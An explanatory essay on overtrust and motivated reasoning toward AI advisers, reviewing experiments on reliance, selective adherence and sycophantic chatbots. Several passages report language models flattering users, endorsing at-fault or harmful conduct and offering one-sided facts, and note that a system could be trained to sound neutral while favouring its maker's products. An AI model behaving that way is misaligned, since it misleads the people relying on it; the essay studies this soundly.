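# Motivated reasoning and overtrust in authorities that seem logical

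## What it means to trust a logical authority too much

Overtrust means trusting or relying on a source more than its accuracy or good faith warrants. Psychologists, philosophers and computer scientists study it in people who take advice from experts, institutions and AI systems. One suspected cause is motivated reasoning, in which people's wish to reach a particular conclusion affects how they search for or weigh evidence. People may also defer because an argument impresses them or because deferring has usually served them well, and these causes can look the same to an observer.

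Someone shopping for a used car studies the photographs, mileage and asking price, and suspects that the seller wants too much. She gives the listing to an AI system and gets the answer that the price is reasonable, followed by a short, even-toned paragraph about the registration year, condition and equipment. She can't think of a reply, so she drops her doubt and buys the car.

We can't tell from this story whether she trusted the system too much, because that depends on how often the system is right about car prices, how often she is, whether she could check any of the reasons, and whether she had already set her heart on the car. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, put 240 people in nearly her position. The participants were adults in Germany and Austria with some experience of buying or assessing used cars. Each judged whether 16 listings were reasonable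 or overpriced, using advice that the researchers had generated beforehand with GPT-5.1, a language model from OpenAI. Three automotive experts supplied the correct answers, and the researchers chose the listings so that the advice was right exactly three-quarters of the time.

### Trust, reliance and good faith

Trust is the belief that an adviser is competent and well-meaning, while reliance is acting on their advice. Experimenters can observe reliance but have to ask people about trust, and the answers often don't match the behavior. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments on AI advice, Raees and Papangelis (2026) point out that one person may think highly of a system merely because it agrees with them, and another may distrust a system but have to use it anyway. In the interview study *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), students considered their human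 instructors more knowledgeable about the subject but relied more on AI because asking a person had social drawbacks.

Trusting a source involves believing both that it is competent, meaning likely to know the answer, and that it is acting in good faith, meaning it will pass on what it knows without misleading. An honest friend who knows nothing about cars deserves trust only for good faith, while an expert dealer with a car to sell deserves it only for competence. Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010), in *Epistemic vigilance*, argue that people have a set of mental mechanisms that guard against both accidental and intentional misinformation. Accidental misinformation comes from incompetence, and intentional misinformation comes from bad faith.

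A long run of correct answers is good evidence of an adviser's competence but much weaker evidence of good faith, since an adviser who stands to gain from one decision can be right on every small matter and still mislead people about that decision.

The word "trust" is disputed when applied to AI systems. *Healthy Distrust in AI systems* (2025) describes a philosophical distinction between genuine trust and mere reliance. People who genuinely trust another party ascribe goodwill and obligation to it, and they feel betrayed when that trust fails. People who merely rely on a technology only count on it to work. They rely on a bridge, for example, without supposing that it wishes them well. With an AI system, the question of good faith may concern the company behind the system or what the system's own behaviour is directed at. Researchers call a system aligned when its behaviour in fact pursues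 what its developers or users intend, and a system can be highly competent without being aligned.

People can sometimes avoid this problem by assessing the argument themselves. Dan Sperber, a philosopher and cognitive scientist, argues that an audience who doubts a speaker's honesty or competence can still accept an argument it is able to assess. His lecture is summarised in *Watch Dan Sperber on Trust versus Argument*, from PERITIA, a European research project on trust in experts. The car buyer could look up what similar cars cost. If she can't or doesn't, she has only the system's word for its reasons, and she is treating it as an epistemic authority, a source whose word people take as a reason to believe something without checking it.

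### Counting the mistakes

Advice can be right or wrong, and a person can follow or reject it. The standard measure of behavioral overtrust uses these four combinations. Suppose a person makes 100 yes-or-no decisions with an adviser who is right in 80 of them.

| | Followed | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice right | 76 | 4 | 80 |
| Advice wrong | 14 | 6 | 20 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

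Because there are only two possible answers, rejecting wrong advice means choosing the right one, so this person makes 76 + 6 = 82 correct decisions. The 14 decisions in the lower left are over-reliance, and the 4 in the upper right are under-reliance.

Following 90% of the advice isn't a fault by itself. If the person had rejected half of the advice at random, they would have followed 40 right answers and rejected 10 wrong ones, for a total of 50 correct decisions. Following everything would have given 80. A second person who also follows 90 times, but has no sense of which advice is good, would follow 72 right answers and 18 wrong ones, and reject 2 wrong ones, for a total of 74 correct decisions. That is eight fewer than the first person, and the difference comes entirely from the first person's ability to tell good advice from bad.

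The table still doesn't show whether a person who followed the advice would have chosen the same answer without it. Suppose the first person wrote down an answer before seeing each piece of advice, and 67 of those first answers were correct. Suppose they already agreed with the adviser in 65 cases, on the right answer in 56 and on the wrong one in 9. In the remaining 35 cases, they disagreed. The adviser was right in 24 of these, and the person switched to the adviser's answer in 20. The person was right in the other 11, but switched in 5. The advice therefore added 20 correct decisions and removed 5, raising the total from 67 to 82.

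*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) defines reliance as the probability of choosing the AI's recommendation when it differs from the human's. By that definition, the rate here is 25 out of 35, or 71%, not 90%. Definitions of over-reliance also differ. Under what Raees and Papangelis call the traditional view, all 14 followed errors count as over-reliance, while *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) counts only the 5 cases in which someone dropped a right first answer for wrong advice. Two research teams could observe the same behaviour and report over-reliance figures that differ almost threefold, so it matters which measure an experiment used.

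There is also no agreed line above which reliance becomes excessive. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026) lists three tests in use. Under the first, reliance is excessive when people accept advice more often than the system is right. The invented person fails this test, accepting 90% of the advice from a system that is right 80% of the time. Under the second, reliance is excessive when people accept wrong suggestions at a higher rate than right ones. The person passes easily, accepting 70% of the wrong suggestions and 95% of the right ones. Under the third and most demanding test, reliance is excessive when people give up correct first answers at a higher rate than incorrect ones. The person passes again, giving up 5 of 11 correct answers and 20 of 24 incorrect ones. The only test the person fails is also the least convincing. Someone who cannot tell good advice from bad, and whose adviser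 is right 80% of the time, does best by following all of it, yet that policy would count as excessive under the first test.

Participants in the car experiment relied on the system too little overall, but they also accepted more than half of its wrong advice. They overrode the advice in 30.5% of trials, and about two thirds of those overrides rejected a correct answer. They were right in 62% to 67% of trials, depending on how much of the system's working they saw, whereas always following the advice would have made them right in 75%. When Mishra and colleagues added written explanations and separate verdicts based on the photographs and on the specifications, participants followed right advice more often (77.4% against 67.8%) and rejected wrong advice less often (35.4% against 43.8%). The second result is less certain, because a test across all four versions of the display found no statistically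 significant difference in how often participants rejected wrong advice. Overall, participants agreed with the system more, with no sign that they got better at telling right advice from wrong.

The experiment cannot show a doubt disappearing, as one does in the opening story, because participants saw the listing and the advice together and nobody recorded what they would have thought alone. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 collect an answer before showing the advice. Only this design can identify people who had the right answer and then abandoned it. Following a machine despite other available information that it is wrong is usually called automation bias.

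The two errors may also differ in how much harm they cause. *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025) considers community health workers in India who consult a chatbot. A worker who rejects a correct answer relies on her training and supervisors instead, but one who acts on a wrong answer may give a patient the wrong dose. The harm from acting on fourteen wrong answers could outweigh the benefit of a great many correct ones. The table measures reliance against accuracy, but it doesn't show whether the adviser acted in good faith, because counting errors doesn't reveal why the adviser was wrong.

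### What makes a source seem logical

A source seems logical when it shows its steps, gives numbers, stays consistent, or uses an unemotional tone. None of these guarantees that its conclusion is true.

Every step in an argument can be correct even though its premise is false. If a car's seller has wound back the odometer, calculating depreciation from the displayed mileage will give the wrong price even if the arithmetic is right. The steps an AI system displays may also have little to do with how it got its answer. Raees and Papangelis note that an AI system can pair a correct prediction with an incorrect explanation, or the reverse. Numbers and references can also lead people to trust a claim too much. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), which reviews earlier experiments, reports that citations can raise trust even when they only weakly support the claim.

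Consistency is harder to dismiss, because agreement between independent sources is normally evidence. Mishra and colleagues deliberately made it uninformative by using a set of listings in which the overall advice was right 75% of the time whether or not the photo-based and specification-based verdicts agreed. Participants who could see the two verdicts agree still followed the advice more. Nobody had told them that agreement was uninformative here, and in ordinary life it would often have been a good sign. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) describes a question-answering contest in which teams that began with a correct answer switched to a wrong one 1.7% of the time overall, but more than 10% of the time when two AI systems agreed on the wrong answer.

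A calm tone is the weakest sign that an authority is trustworthy. It may suggest that nobody's feelings or interests have biased the answer, but a company can train a system to sound neutral while it favours the company's products, so the tone is evidence of good faith only if bad faith would have sounded different.

### Wishes, goals and confidence

So far the buyer has had no preferences about the answer, but suppose she badly wants the car. Research on motivated reasoning distinguishes an accuracy goal, which is to reach a correct conclusion, from a directional goal, which is to reach a preferred one. The theory in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (Kunda, 1990) uses this distinction throughout. The buyer can have both goals at once, wanting to know the fair price and wanting it to be the one on the listing. Wishful thinking is a narrower idea. It means judging something more likely because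 one wants it to be true, as when a supporter gives her team a 70% chance on a record that justifies 50%. A belief held largely for this reason is a case of wish fulfilment.

A person with a directional goal would show selective adherence, which means following advice more often when it fits what they already believe or want. An AI system may add to this bias through sycophancy, a tendency to agree with or flatter users when the evidence does not support it. For example, if a buyer mentions how much she loves the car, the system may appraise it too favorably.

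How much people's wishes bias their reasoning is less settled than the familiarity of the idea suggests. *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning* (Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller, 2025) identifies three gaps in the research. One is that researchers don't know which wishes are enough to trigger motivated reasoning. A coffee drinker who hears that coffee is unhealthy may resist the news because it spoils a pleasure, or only because being a coffee drinker is part of their identity. If motivated reasoning occurs only when a person's identity is at stake, much everyday advice-taking doesn't involve it, though there is some evidence of similar biases in abstract learning tasks that have no bearing on anyone's self-image.

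The mechanism is also uncertain. People might remember welcome facts better, seek them out, or judge them less critically. The effect on memory is small on average and varies widely between studies. The evidence is clearest for biased judgment, which may occur because people build better arguments against unwelcome information or because they stop examining welcome information sooner. The second explanation would fit a buyer who stops reading after seeing the word "reasonable."

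The most important open question here is whether a given bias comes from a wish at all, since people tend to want what they also believe. A conservative or a liberal who rates a study supporting their side as sound may be indulging a preference, or may be comparing the study with what they already believed. Hutmacher and colleagues add that experiments cannot settle whether making that comparison is irrational. On one view, it is sensible to look harder for flaws in a claim that conflicts with well-grounded beliefs, while on another, people should judge a study's quality without regard to its conclusion. Two researchers could therefore agree on every measurement and still disagree about whether they had found a fault in people's reasoning.

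Overconfidence is a separate matter from motivation, and it comes in three forms that Moore and Healy, in *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, distinguished in 2008:

- Overestimation: a student thinks he got five quiz questions right when he got three.
- Overplacement: a student thinks her score was the best in the class when half the class beat it.
- Overprecision: people give ranges that they are 90% sure contain the length of the Nile and similar quantities, and the ranges contain the true figure less than half the time.

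Lumping these together causes confusion because the first two tend to move in opposite directions. On hard tasks, people overestimate their own scores but believe they did worse than others. Moore and Healy attribute this to imperfect information rather than vanity. People have imperfect information about their own performance and worse information about everyone else's, so they pull both estimates towards what they expected beforehand, and the estimate of others further. Suppose everyone expects to score 5 on a quiz, but it is unexpectedly hard and everyone scores 2. A typical person might guess 3 for themselves and 4 for the rest, overestimating their own score but underestimating their rank.

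The forms of overconfidence affect people taking advice in different ways. A buyer who overestimates her ability to judge cars will reject advice she should have taken. A buyer who underplaces herself, ranking her skill too low relative to others because pricing cars feels hard, may defer to a system no better than she is. Overprecision, or being too sure that a belief is correct, can also affect beliefs taken from others, as when she reads an answer from a source that is right 75% of the time and becomes 99% sure of it.

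### Three explanations of deference

The wish account holds that people accept an authority's answer because they like its conclusion, and that they use the reasoning mainly to justify their belief when they or others ask why they hold it.

According to the appearance account, an argument that looks logical is enough to persuade people, whatever its conclusion. They rely on its steps, figures and calm tone instead of checking it, so they are about as likely to believe a false claim as a true one if both are presented well.

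According to the rational account, deference is a sensible response to the evidence people have, because checking takes time and effort and the source usually knows more than they do. Some of the resulting beliefs are false, either because even a good policy sometimes fails or because the evidence about the source was misleading.

These accounts differ on what would have changed the buyer's mind. Suppose she had hoped to find the car overpriced because she wanted an excuse to keep her money. On the wish account, the same paragraph would not have removed her doubt. On the appearance account, it would have worked just as well. On the rational account, her hope is irrelevant, but her prior matters, meaning how probable she thought it was that the price was fair before she read the advice.

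Or suppose the system had returned only the word "reasonable". If appearances persuade her, we would expect her to keep her doubts more often. A rational buyer might do the same, since good reasons often go with good answers, but she would stop caring about the paragraph once she learned that it had no connection with accuracy. If she found out that the system had misjudged the last ten cars, she would discount its next verdict whether or not she liked that verdict. A wishful buyer would remember the failures mostly when the verdict was unwelcome, and a buyer whom appearances persuade would again be at risk of believing the next fluent paragraph.

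All three can be true of the same person. She may have sound reasons to consult the system, be too impressed by its prose, and read the paragraph less closely because she wants the car.

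## The view that people trust the source that says what they want to hear

According to the wish account, the used-car buyer dropped her doubt about the price because the AI system's answer was what she wanted to hear. That is too simple, because wanting something to be true rarely makes anyone believe it. People who long to be rich, for example, don't conclude that they are. Kunda built her theory around this limit, and the theory also suggests why a wishful person would want a source that looks logical.

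### From a wish to a reasoned belief

In Kunda's theory, someone who wants a conclusion to be true searches memory for beliefs and rules that would support it. A student who hopes to do well at university may remember more of her past successes than her failures. She may then combine what she remembers into a new belief, such as a theory about why a personality like hers suits academic work. She is trying to build a case that would persuade a dispassionate observer, and she believes the conclusion only if she succeeds, however much she wants it to be true.

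The student thinks she has been objective because each step resembles ordinary reasoning. She doesn't notice that she consulted only part of what she knows, or that she might have justified the opposite conclusion if she had wanted it to be true. Kunda calls this the "illusion of objectivity", a phrase she takes from the psychologists Pyszczynski and Greenberg.

The buyer can go through the same steps. She remembers a colleague who paid more for a similar car, and the rule that well-kept cars hold their value, but not the rule that private sellers start high. Still, she has no figures, and she knows that "it looks well kept" wouldn't satisfy a sceptical friend, so on her own she stays doubtful. The system's paragraph gives her a reason she couldn't supply herself. It comes from an outside source, mentions the registration year and the equipment, and is something she could repeat to the friend.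 A gushing salesman wouldn't have helped, because she couldn't have cited him to convince herself or anyone else.

*Talking to Ourselves Through a Smart Mirror* (2026), a theoretical preprint, applies this idea to language models. It argues that people ask leading questions, stop when they get a fluent answer, and then treat it as an independent check on what they already thought. It also suggests that people feel less responsible if the answer is wrong.

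Psychologists disagree about which stage of reasoning wishes affect. In a model by Arie Kruglanski and his colleagues, people reason in much the same way whatever they want, but their wishes affect when they stop. A buyer might read no further than the word "reasonable", for example. Kunda allows for early stopping but thinks that wishes also change which beliefs and rules people consider. In that case, the buyer might read every line and still go wrong because she checked the wrong things. Advice to slow down and read carefully would therefore help more if Kruglanski's model is right than if Kunda's is.

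Kunda also reviewed experiments on what makes people reason more carefully. Participants who expected to justify their judgements to others relied less on first impressions and ethnic stereotypes. In Philip Tetlock's experiments, this happened only when participants learned of the requirement before seeing the evidence. Telling them afterwards made no difference, even though they had not yet given their judgement. If the same holds for advice, a warning printed underneath an AI system's answer would come too late to make readers judge the answer more carefully.

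The theory is moderate, which makes it plausible but hard to refute. It predicts that people will accept strong evidence for conclusions they dislike, so their wishes should matter most when the evidence is mixed. Its account of how people search their memory is one of its less secure claims, because wishes have little effect on memory on average.

### What people may be wishing for

"What people want to hear" covers several wishes, which lead to different behaviour. The buyer may want to hear that the price is fair, and should then show selective adherence, following advice more readily when it supports that answer.

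She may instead want somebody reliable to make the decision for her. Then she should accept either verdict with relief, and more readily the more helpless she feels. An experimenter who looked only for selective adherence would miss this wish.

Or she may already have paid for the car and want to have chosen well. Kunda links her theory to research on cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their beliefs conflict with each other or with what they have done. A smoker who hears that smoking is harmful can relieve the discomfort by finding reasons to doubt it. A buyer who has signed the papers can relieve hers by asking an AI system whether she got a good deal, in a tone that makes clear which answer she hopes for. Hutmacher and colleagues say that motivated reasoning probably grows with how much a question matters to a person's identity. If they are right, the wish to have chosen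 well should be among the stronger ones, because it concerns her opinion of herself.

### Wanting someone reliable to decide

In *The Future of an Illusion* (1927), Sigmund Freud, the founder of psychoanalysis, traced religion to the wish for a protector. Children are helpless and count on a father to keep them safe. Adults find they are still helpless against nature and death, and come to believe in a more powerful father. Freud called this belief an illusion, meaning a belief held largely because it fulfils a wish. An illusion needn't be false. Freud gave the example of a girl of modest family who expects a prince to marry her, and noted that a few such marriages have taken place.

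By this definition, the buyer could have an illusion about a system that is excellent at pricing cars. Testing the system's accuracy wouldn't show whether she has one, because Freud's definition depends on why she trusts it. To conclude that she does, a psychologist would need evidence that her trust rises and falls with her need for someone to trust.

Psychologists who study compensatory control have tried to show something close to this. They propose that people who feel they lack control over their own lives compensate by believing more firmly that an outside force, such as God or the government, is in control. In *God and the Government*, Kay, Gaucher and colleagues (2008) asked some participants to recall an event they had no control over and others to recall one they had controlled. The first group then expressed more belief in a God who controls events. A person in the same state of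 mind might also turn to a machine that always has an answer.

The result has not replicated. Hoogeveen, Wagenmakers and colleagues (2018), in *Compensatory Control and Religious Beliefs*, repeated the experiment with 829 people in the United States and the Netherlands, with Kay on the team. Recalling a loss of control had no effect on belief in either country. Americans who generally felt less in control of their lives believed more in a controlling God, but the Dutch participants didn't show this pattern. The American correlation also can't establish that the feeling caused the belief.

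Karataş and Cutright (2023) come closer to the buyer's situation in *Thinking about God Increases Acceptance of Artificial Intelligence in Decision-Making*. In a series of preregistered experiments, they found that people reminded of God were more willing to consider an AI system's recommendations and relied less on human ones. The researchers explain that thinking about God makes people feel small, which reminds them that humans make mistakes, so they rely less on human advisers. The result could look like a longing for a higher authority, transferred from God to the machine, but the researchers' explanation requires only that people revise their opinion of human competence.

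The experiments measured openness to advice, not whether people accepted bad advice. Studies of reminders of God have also had mixed results. A preregistered replication by Gomes and McCullough in 2015 failed to reproduce a well-known finding that such reminders make people more generous in a money-sharing game. So there is currently little good evidence that people defer because they want a reliable authority to exist. The wish to save effort, which Hutmacher and colleagues list among the motives that might bias reasoning, may explain much of the same behaviour. The buyer may simply want to stop thinking about cars. But saving effort is also a good reason to ask an expert, so this motive is consistent with the rational account as well.

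### Following the advice that fits

The evidence for selective adherence is stronger, though not as strong as its frequent citation might suggest. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, describe two findings from American criminal justice, where courts use computed scores to estimate the risk that a defendant will reoffend. Megan Stevenson studied records from Kentucky and found that judges overrode low risk scores more often for black defendants than for white defendants with similar scores. Green and Chen asked members of the public to estimate the risk, and found that they followed the score more when it predicted high risk for a black defendant or low risk for a white one.

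Neither study compared the algorithm with a human adviser, so neither can show whether an algorithm makes this behaviour worse. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc thought it might, because people regard algorithms as neutral, and a prejudiced official could treat an algorithm's score as a respectable reason to act on that prejudice. This is the wish account's claim about logical-looking sources, and the two researchers tested it in the Netherlands.

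Their participants acted as board members of an imaginary secondary school. Three teachers had finished a trial year, the school could keep two, and each participant chose the one to let go. For each teacher, participants saw a personnel officer's short written evaluation and a score from 1 to 10 predicting how well she would perform. The researchers told some participants that the scores came from a machine-learning algorithm and others that they came from consultants. Everyone read that the scores were 95% accurate. The teacher with the lowest score never had the worst written evaluation, so anyone who dismissed her had followed the score over the personnel officer's evaluation.

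Few people followed the advice from either source. In the first experiment, with 605 members of the public, 11.5% followed the algorithm and 11.9% followed the consultants. In the second, with 904 people, the figures were 10.8% and 9.5%. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc therefore found no automation bias, which they had defined as following an algorithm more than a human expert whose advice was equally contradicted.

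The second experiment also tested for selective adherence. For half the participants, the lowest-scoring teacher had a typical Dutch surname, and for the other half she was called El Amrani, a common name among Dutch people of Moroccan descent, whom others in the Netherlands often stereotype negatively. Among the 792 participants of Dutch descent, 12.3% followed the score when it counted against El Amrani and 8.6% when it counted against a teacher with a Dutch name. The third experiment repeated the procedure with 1,345 civil servants, 1,203 of them of Dutch descent. Broken down by the source of the score, the percentages who followed it were:

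| | Algorithm | Consultants |
|---|---|---|
| Public, Dutch name | 10.6 | 6.2 |
| Public, Moroccan name | 11.6 | 12.9 |
| Civil servants, Dutch name | 5.9 | 10.7 |
| Civil servants, Moroccan name | 2.7 | 7.1 |

The effect among the public is fragile. The percentages work out to about 47 of 383 people against 35 of 409, so the finding depends on about fourteen decisions. At the usual threshold, it is statistically significant on a one-sided test, which counts only differences in the predicted direction (p = .042), but not on the more common two-sided test (p = .083). When the researchers left out participants who hadn't read the task properly, the effect shrank to 9.5% against 7% and was no longer significant on either test.

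Alon-Barkat and Busuioc conclude that selective adherence occurs with both kinds of advice, because they found no statistically significant difference between them. But the table shows a gap of 6.7 percentage points for the consultants and only 1 point for the algorithm. Too few people followed either score for the experiment to establish whether that difference was real. The results don't support the idea that an algorithm makes prejudice easier to act on, since the gap was smaller with the algorithm.

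The civil servants showed the opposite pattern, following the score less often when it counted against El Amrani (5.0% compared with 8.3%). They also followed the algorithm less than the consultants. The researchers surveyed them in February 2021, just after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal had brought down the government. The tax authority had used a learning algorithm, with nationality among its criteria, to pick out benefit claims for officials to check by hand. The officials discriminated too. The authority wrongly accused many families of fraud, most of them with dual nationality, and some had to repay tens of thousands of euros and went bankrupt.

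Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think the scandal made the civil servants more alert to discrimination. A third of them mentioned it when asked for an example of a public body using an algorithm, and those who hadn't known of any such use didn't distrust the algorithm significantly more than they distrusted the consultants. The researchers also consider the possibility that the civil servants, who were answering a panel with government links, wanted to look unprejudiced. The scandal is more troubling than anything in the experiments, because the officials who were there to catch the algorithm's errors shared its bias.

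It is unclear whether any of this involves a wish, because the participants gained nothing if El Amrani lost her job, and a stereotype is at least as much a belief as a preference. Experiments in this field often have trouble separating the two.

### Chatbots that take the user's side

Chatbots offer a more direct test, because researchers can instruct the same one to agree with one person and disagree with another. Rathje and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, did this in three experiments with 3,285 people, four political topics and four language models. Participants preferred chatbots that validated their opinions to ones that challenged them, and chose to talk to the agreeable ones. After a short conversation with an agreeable chatbot, they held more extreme views and felt more certain of them. They also rated themselves further above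 average in intelligence, empathy and other good qualities, a form of overplacement.

The most useful result for the wish account is that people considered the agreeable chatbots unbiased and the disagreeable ones highly biased. They seem to have taken agreement as a sign of fairness, as we would expect from the illusion of objectivity. If they had simply enjoyed flattery, they could have called the agreeable chatbots pleasant but biased.

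People can still recognise sycophancy. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), participants rated chatbots designed to be high or low in sycophancy, and the average ratings differed by more than two standard deviations, a very large gap. Participants noticed uncritical agreement and fawning far more clearly than excess enthusiasm. Two differences may reconcile these results. A questionnaire about flattery makes people look for it, which they may not do when they are enjoying a conversation. People can also notice that a chatbot is being sycophantic and still think it is right.

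Most people have political opinions they want to keep. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) studied something closer to the wish to have behaved well. They first measured how often ordinary AI systems side with their users. They collected 2,000 posts from an internet forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong, choosing only posts whose writers had been judged at fault by other members. On average, 11 widely used language models told the writer they were not at fault in 51% of cases. On a separate set of statements describing irresponsible, deceptive or harmful acts, the models endorsed the user's conduct in 47% of their clear verdicts.

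Cheng and colleagues ran two experiments with a total of 1,604 people. In one, participants read about a quarrel and imagined themselves as the person at fault. In the other, they recalled a quarrel from their own lives and discussed it with an AI system for eight rounds. Some participants got a sycophantic system and others got one that didn't automatically take their side. Those with the sycophantic system rated themselves more in the right, by 2.04 points on a seven-point scale in the imagined quarrel and 1.04 points in their own. They were also less willing to apologise or make amends, by 1.45 points in the imagined quarrel and 0.49 in their own. They rated the system's answers about 9% higher in quality, trusted it more, and were more inclined to use it again. Participants' personality and attitudes to AI made little difference to these effects.

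This looks like what the wish account predicts, and participants did trust the source that told them they had behaved well. But Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, point out that Cheng and colleagues had no group that made up its mind without AI, so the design leaves open which of the two systems changed people's minds. Suppose people who talked to nobody would have rated themselves 5 out of 7. The one-point gap in the real quarrels could mean that the sycophantic system raised people to 6, or that the other system lowered them to 4. The second possibility would be hard for the wish account to explain, because people who had every reason to think well of themselves would have listened to a machine that suggested they hadn't behaved well.

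The same issue arises with Rathje and colleagues. According to their abstract, the disagreeable chatbots made people's views less extreme and less certain. Conlon and Schwardmann describe the findings more cautiously, saying that standard chatbots had no effect and that chatbots explicitly told to agree or disagree shifted attitudes only sometimes. If the abstract's version is right even some of the time, people took in some of what a chatbot told them and became less sure of their politics, even though they disliked the chatbot and considered it highly biased.

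### Flattery and one-sided facts

Rathje and colleagues also looked at which part of a sycophantic answer had which effect, and their finding is the main objection to the wish account. An agreeable chatbot can validate its users by telling them that their view is thoughtful or understandable, and it can give them only facts that support that view. The one-sided facts accounted for users becoming more extreme and more certain, while validation accounted for how much they enjoyed the conversation.

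Suppose a chatbot gives the buyer four true reasons why the price is fair and leaves out four equally good reasons why it isn't. Someone with no interest in the car would also conclude that the price was fair, unless they knew the chatbot had left things out. The buyer's belief would be wrong because of the evidence she got, and her wish needn't have affected how she reasoned about it. Formal models described in *Talking to Ourselves Through a Smart Mirror* suggest that even an ideal reasoner can grow falsely confident this way.

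An exploratory result from Cheng and colleagues fits this explanation. Their sycophantic system was less likely to mention the other person in the quarrel or to consider that person's point of view. Participants may have felt more in the right because the conversation left out the other person's side.

*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) reports an experiment in which 557 participants tried to discover a hidden rule with a chatbot's help. They had no stake in what the rule was, though they may still have wanted to guess right. The task was a version of Peter Wason's 1960 experiment, in which people tend to test only examples that fit their first guess and so fail to find out that it is wrong. Conlon and Schwardmann cite the results as evidence that using AI may make this habit worse.

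The wish account now applies only to an earlier stage, where people's wishes seem to affect which sources they enjoy, trust and go back to. Someone who picks a chatbot because it is agreeable will get one-sided facts from it, but may weigh those facts sensibly. A wish can also affect the answer by changing how someone asks the question. Conlon and Schwardmann sent ordinary chatbots standard opening messages that mentioned which way the user was leaning. The chatbots were 23 percentage points more likely to raise a consideration when it favoured that leaning. So a buyer who types "I love this car, is the price fair?" may get a more favourable selection of facts than one who types only "Is the price fair?" The first buyer would end up believing what she wanted to believe without having reasoned badly about the reply.

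### When people have a decision to make

If people usually trust the source that says what they want to hear, those who consult a chatbot before deciding should move further in the direction they were already leaning. Conlon and Schwardmann tested this with 1,510 Americans in March 2026. Each participant did ten of 30 tasks from economics and neighbouring fields, which included investing money, sharing it with a stranger, estimating a tax bill and deciding how much to pay for two bags of coffee. Participants first reported which way they were leaning, and were then randomly assigned either to decide at once or to talk to a chatbot for about three minutes first. Some chatbots behaved like ordinary commercial products, and others had instructions to help people feel confident in their leaning.

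The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic. It flattered people, and 62% of the considerations it raised supported what they were already inclined to do. Yet it moved their decisions away from those inclinations. Without a chatbot, people who leaned in opposite directions ended up about one standard deviation apart. Talking to the ordinary chatbot narrowed that gap by 0.22 standard deviations, or roughly a fifth. When the researchers asked 249 experts to predict the result, 82% thought the chatbot would drive people further apart.

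Conlon and Schwardmann think the answers were informative enough to outweigh their slant. Even a chatbot that mostly agrees will mention some things its user hadn't thought of, and those are more likely to count against the user's leaning. In tasks with a correct answer, people who talked to the ordinary chatbot made smaller errors than people who decided alone. When the chatbot was instructed to be more sycophantic, the share of its considerations that supported the user's leaning rose to 77%, and people ended up about as far apart as they would have been without a chatbot. In these tasks, then, even strong sycophancy only cancelled out the benefit of the conversation.

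Across the tasks, the share of supporting arguments predicted people's decisions better than the chatbot's agreement did, and flattery was the weakest predictor. This agrees with what Rathje and colleagues found about certainty, and most of the decisions involved real money.

A defender of the wish account can reply that these participants had leanings but hardly any wishes. Someone inclined to guess high on a tax question doesn't care whether the true figure is high, but most people do care whether they treated a friend badly, or whom they vote for. The reply has some force, but the 30 tasks included moral questions and decisions about other people's money, and the ordinary chatbot had much the same effect on those. Only the coffee task gave any real sign that the chatbot pushed people further the way they were leaning, and what someone would pay for coffee depends a good deal on what they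 like. However, that result was only on the edge of statistical significance (p = .054), and one such result among 30 tasks could easily be chance.

Participants in the study also found the more sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one, and were somewhat less willing to use it again, which complicates the idea that people seek out flattery. Rathje and colleagues, by contrast, had compared agreeable chatbots with disagreeable ones. Together, the two studies suggest that people dislike contradiction more than they want praise, and that ordinary chatbots already agree about as much as most people want.

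Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, found a similar pattern in everyday tasks. They gave one language model, GPT-5.4-mini, different sets of instructions. An "objective" version was instructed to judge claims on their merits, stay respectful, and hold its position unless the user offered a good reason to change it. Two other versions were mildly and strongly sycophantic, and a baseline version had no special instructions. To measure how well each version resisted pressure, the researchers first had a simulated user argue repeatedly for a wrong answer. The objective version still gave the right answer at the end 82% of the time, the baseline version 60%, and the strongly sycophantic version 9%.

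Then 200 people discussed three policy questions with one of the versions, such as whether a four-day week should become standard. They rated their trust in the objective version at 3.73 out of 5 on average, compared with 4.26 for the baseline chatbot, and also found the objective version less respectful and less satisfying. The sycophantic versions did no better than the baseline on any of these ratings. The objective version was the least likely to give in to a wrong claim, but participants hadn't seen the accuracy tests that showed this, and a policy debate gave them little chance to find out which version was more reliable.

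Although people approved of some versions more than others, they changed their opinion rating in about 37% of discussions, with no significant difference between versions. Their confidence fell in 13.9% of discussions with the objective version and 3.6% with the baseline, which might suggest that disagreement made some people less sure even though they disliked it. But confidence also fell in 9.7% of discussions with the strongly sycophantic version, and the overall difference between the four versions narrowly missed significance after the researchers corrected for multiple tests.

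In a second study, 198 people wrote emails and revised them with feedback from one of the versions. They had a practical reason to want criticism, since a complaint about a wrong order works better if it is clear. Those who used the objective version added more words to their drafts than those who used the mildly sycophantic one, but a language model's grades for the quality of the final emails did not differ significantly between the two groups. The emails may have been too easy to write for better criticism to make a measurable difference.

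Naveed and Fain can't say why people trusted the objective version less, because the instructions changed both how much the model agreed and how warmly it wrote. People may have resented being contradicted, which would fit the wish account, or they may have found the model's manner cold. To separate the two, someone would have to compare how much people trust a chatbot that disagrees warmly with how much they trust one that agrees coldly.

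## The view that the appearance of reasoning is enough to win assent

Naveed and Fain couldn't tell whether people trusted the objective chatbot less because it contradicted them or because of how it wrote. According to the appearance account, advice written with signs of careful reasoning persuades people whatever its conclusion.

The case for this view begins with how little people can check for themselves. A buyer can't inspect ten thousand past sales, and a patient can't rerun a drug trial, but both can quickly see whether an answer comes with reasons. Careful people usually give better reasons than careless ones, so treating an answer that looks reasoned as probably right saves a lot of work and often succeeds. The shortcut fails when someone makes an answer look reasoned without doing the reasoning, which is much easier, and a person who relies on the shortcut won't notice the difference.

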